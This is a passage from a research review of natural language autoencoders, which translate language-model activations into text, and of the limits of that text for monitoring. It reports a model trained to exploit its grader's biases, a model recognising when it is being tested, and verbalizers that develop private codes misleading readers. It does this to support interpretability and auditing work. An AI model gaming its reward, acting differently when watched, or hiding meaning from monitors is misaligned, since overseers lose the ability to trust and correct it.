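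Reinforcement learning then takes over, and needs no summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions z of each activation x, and each description earns a reward based on

r = −‖x − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Training makes the descriptions with the higher rewards more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict x from the new descriptions.

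This reward doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. In addition to the warm start, a penalty on the KL divergence between the verbalizer and its warm-started version discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from fluent English. With both safeguards, the NLAs for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

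### Editing the text to change the model

If the descriptions capture something the model uses, editing them should change its behavior in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the real activation:

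x → x + α‖x‖ Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

Using the difference cancels any error that the reconstructor makes on both versions. With α large enough, the edit worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning of rhymes. A description can therefore be good enough for steering even when its reconstruction can't replace the activation.

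The added vector might also have promoted the word "mouse" without changing any plan. A second edit avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that increased the share of odd answers more effectively than a random vector did. The behavior itself depended on small details of the prompt and on how the model was run.

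NLAs have also helped audit a model with a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit the known biases of the system that graded it, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other tools. But the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the motive. The answer may therefore have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the activation, which may not matter to an auditor but affects whether the text is a translation.

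Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also found evidence that NLA descriptions carry useful information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, they asked Qwen3-8B to guess when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model guessed better from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the original text.

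### How many of the claims are true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the false claims in NLA descriptions confabulations. When the input was about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true.

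Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. But the results for single texts were so noisy that the error is only a weak guide to whether any one claim is true.

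If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do, training should gradually remove the false ones, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the Claude NLAs and rose in smaller open models. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and found that the share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs for three open models and checked every claim against the text before the activation. As reconstruction improved, the number of unsupported claims and badly written passages rose. An index combining the two correlated with variance explained at 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so this does not show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. Lek and colleagues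 leave open whether better reconstruction has to come with more confabulation.

They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The text did not support, or contradicted, between 76% and 93% of the claims. This standard is strict, since a correct statement about what the model expects next could count as unsupported if the text does not imply it. But some claims were plainly wrong. For a sentence about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three different names, all wrong.

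Yet the same descriptions were informative. Another language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. During training, the descriptions came to include more false claims, but they also became better at distinguishing closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book".

In their most telling experiment, Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA on summaries in which they had asked Claude to make every statement false. By the end of training, it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary NLA, even though 99.3% of its claims were false. Reinforcement learning did remove useless text. When every summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared in fewer than 100 training steps, presumably because a sentence that appears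 in every description gives no information about a particular activation.

### How false text can reconstruct an activation

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "rewarded" wherever an accurate one would write "penalized", and vice versa, and its reconstructor swapped the two words back before reconstructing the activation. The reconstructions and any scores based on them would be unchanged, but a person who read the text in the ordinary way would be wrong each time. The warm start and the KL penalty make a wholesale swap unlikely, but the reconstruction score does nothing to prevent it.

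Real NLAs may not need a code of this kind, because a rough idea of the text is enough to reconstruct much of an activation. In Zhang and Turner's experiment, the false summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which described the last token, reached 0.67 of variance explained. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached 0.64. Since a model computes its activations from the prompt, a verbalizer that could quote the whole prompt would in principle allow a perfect reconstruction without interpreting anything. The length limit rules this out for long texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw only partial quotation.

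Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. The audit used Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and scored reconstructions by

score = (cos(x̂, x) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the average cosine between a reconstruction and the wrong activation. Dingeto then changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and called the claim grounded if the score fell by more than a threshold. The unedited descriptions scored 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 claims were grounded (4.2% with the most lenient threshold and 1.6% with the strictest).

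This is a lower bound, because the reconstructor isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, a similar test recovered it only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 8%. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly lowered the score, whereas masking their content words lowered it sharply, which suggests that the score depends mostly on their general meaning. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general topic. The verbalizer may therefore invent details largely because it cannot recover them from the activation.

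### Private wording

Dingeto found a different problem in a small synthetic setting. A model read stories and advertisements built from templates, so the facts behind each activation were known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false words that the reconstruction depends on. For example, the verbalizer might write "red" whenever an object is blue, and the reconstructor might learn to treat "red" as blue. Changing the word would then damage the reconstruction, so the false claim would pass the test for grounding. One code used a slot for a fact that the model had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained that fact.

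Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. None of these changes greatly reduced the variance explained. This rules out codes that depend on exact wording or order, but a code that uses "red" to mean blue could remain, because paraphrase and translation usually preserve false claims.

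A better check is to give the text to a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer. This reconstructor interprets "red" as red, so a private code should stop working, while true claims should still help. Dingeto found that, for the facts that carried codes, the share of claims on which the reconstruction depended fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. If the new reconstructor had just been worse, the true claims would have become less grounded too.

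Denamganaï ran a similar check on two released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another family of NLAs used the text to pick out true statements at least as well as the original reconstructor did. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, which suggests that this NLA relied partly on a private code. Neither NLA was good at the task, so private codes are not the main reason that released NLAs mislead readers.

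Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that a linear probe can still read chosen facts. After this training, the private codes disappeared in the synthetic setting. In Pythia-160M, a newly trained verbalizer's statements about the chosen words were true about 45% of the time, up from 6%. Like adapting models to fit their SAEs, this doesn't help someone who wants to understand a model that already exists.

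### What the reward overlooks

Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the reward, which judges a description by a single reconstructed point. Many activations could lead the verbalizer to write the same text. Let m be their average. For a reconstruction u of length one, the expected squared error is 2 − 2 m·u, which is smallest when u points in the same direction as m. The best possible error is therefore

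2 − 2‖m‖

and depends on nothing about those activations except their average.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). With no description, the average is zero and the best possible error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the candidates, but the average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is also zero, so the error is still 2. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for this description, even though it is true and useful to the reader.

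Flow-NLA, the method that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and asks it to remove the noise. For example, if the true activation is (1, 0), shrinking it by a factor of 0.8 and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 might give (0.5, 0.5), which is equally close to the candidates on the right and at the top. Without the text, the best estimate is about (0.40, 0.40), with a squared error of 0.52. The word "horizontal" rules out the top candidate, so the best estimate moves to (0.80, 0) and the error falls to 0.04. The verbalizer's reward adds up such errors over many noise levels, from almost pure noise to almost none. Averaged over the possible noise, the word is now worth about 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the correct value for a word that halves the number of candidates.

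The table compares the final NLAs. The false-claim columns give the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support. Accuracy is the share of questions about the text that another model answered correctly from the description alone.

| Model | False claims, ordinary | False claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
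| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA also cut writing defects by roughly a third to a half. It made these gains while losing almost no information, but most claims are still unsupported. The four-direction example doesn't fully explain the gains, because it shows that the ordinary reward ignores some true information but not that it favors false claims. Lek and colleagues accept that their new reward can still favor unsupported wording. The new reward also changes what translating back means, since a description now corresponds to a range of possible activations instead of one.

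Bazzani and Mossing followed 500 steps of ordinary training with 50 steps that rewarded each description for its accuracy, as scored by a language model. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little harm to most other abilities. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions instead became vague and hedged. The scorer could only check claims about the text and its likely continuations, so it neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones an auditor most wants to rely on.

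### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. It gives a hypothetical description which says that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then claims that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, the reconstruction score would stay the same if the second part were deleted or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, the verbalizer gets credit for moving the vector closer to the target, whether or not the claim is true.

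They read the deletion experiment in the same way. False claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score measures closeness and truth matters only because true claims tend to be close. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test any claim about what the model was doing.

Anthropic's researchers checked NLA descriptions against other evidence rather than relying on the reconstruction score. In one case, the descriptions suggested that an early version of Opus 4.6 took an English-speaking user to be a native speaker of Russian, which might explain why it sometimes answered in Russian. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They also compared descriptions from tests and ordinary use, and found signs that the model recognized a test on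 26% of problems in a coding benchmark but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic generally reduced these signs.

Šekrst and Geld accept these checks as evidence that the descriptions track something real, but object that the checks do not establish what it is. A state that registers how artificial a prompt looks would respond to the same changes as a belief about being tested. Similarly, the change in behavior after the reward edit shows that the state affects the choice of number, but not that the state is a belief. Their objection seems right, though it sets a demanding standard. Few interpretability methods can distinguish a belief from a representation with the same causes and effects, and an auditor can often act on the finding without settling the question. The more practical problem is that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden goals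 and deception, where people would most like to use NLAs.

Denamganaï tested the difference between identifying a conversation and describing it. A language model read an NLA description and tried to pick the true account of a conversation over false ones. A score of 0% meant it did no better than with a shuffled description, and 100% meant it was always right. When the false accounts came from other conversations, monitors that used the descriptions or the activations scored 58% to 74% on Qwen2.5-7B. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two claims, the language model scored 12% on Qwen and about 25% on Gemma. It scored 92% to 100% when given the transcript.

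Readers can answer those questions from the transcript, so Denamganaï also tried one that the transcript does not answer, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe found this information in the activations of both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing ran a related test on Qwen3-8B, in which neither longer training nor a better NLA helped, and they suspected that activations might contain little information of this kind. The probe results suggest that, at least in the two models Denamganaï tested, the activations do contain this information but the NLA descriptions omit it.

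### Readers that answer questions

Other methods use examples with known answers to train a language model to read activations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) trains a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations, such as what a hidden system prompt said. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) broadened the training to include yes-or-no classification and predicting the text around an activation. Neither method translates the answer back into an activation, so neither can be tested with a round trip. Both are trained to answer correctly, but only on questions whose answers researchers already know.

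A researcher can ask an oracle about something specific, whereas an NLA's description may never mention it. But the oracle can also use the question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%, and that the oracles confidently gave made-up answers. They consider an unprompted mention of Russian in an NLA description to be stronger evidence than a "yes" from an oracle asked about Russian. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), the reader likewise writes a description before it receives any question.

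In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced vagueness and false statements, mainly by training on better conversations. They also point out that an oracle can do well by inferring the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that, which reveals nothing that the text would not. The same applies to NLAs. In an informal test by Karvonen and colleagues, an oracle flagged two of three factual errors in a model's answer, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well. In Denamganaï's harder test, the language model scored 19% when given an oracle's answer instead of the NLA description, so training on known answers does not solve the problem either.
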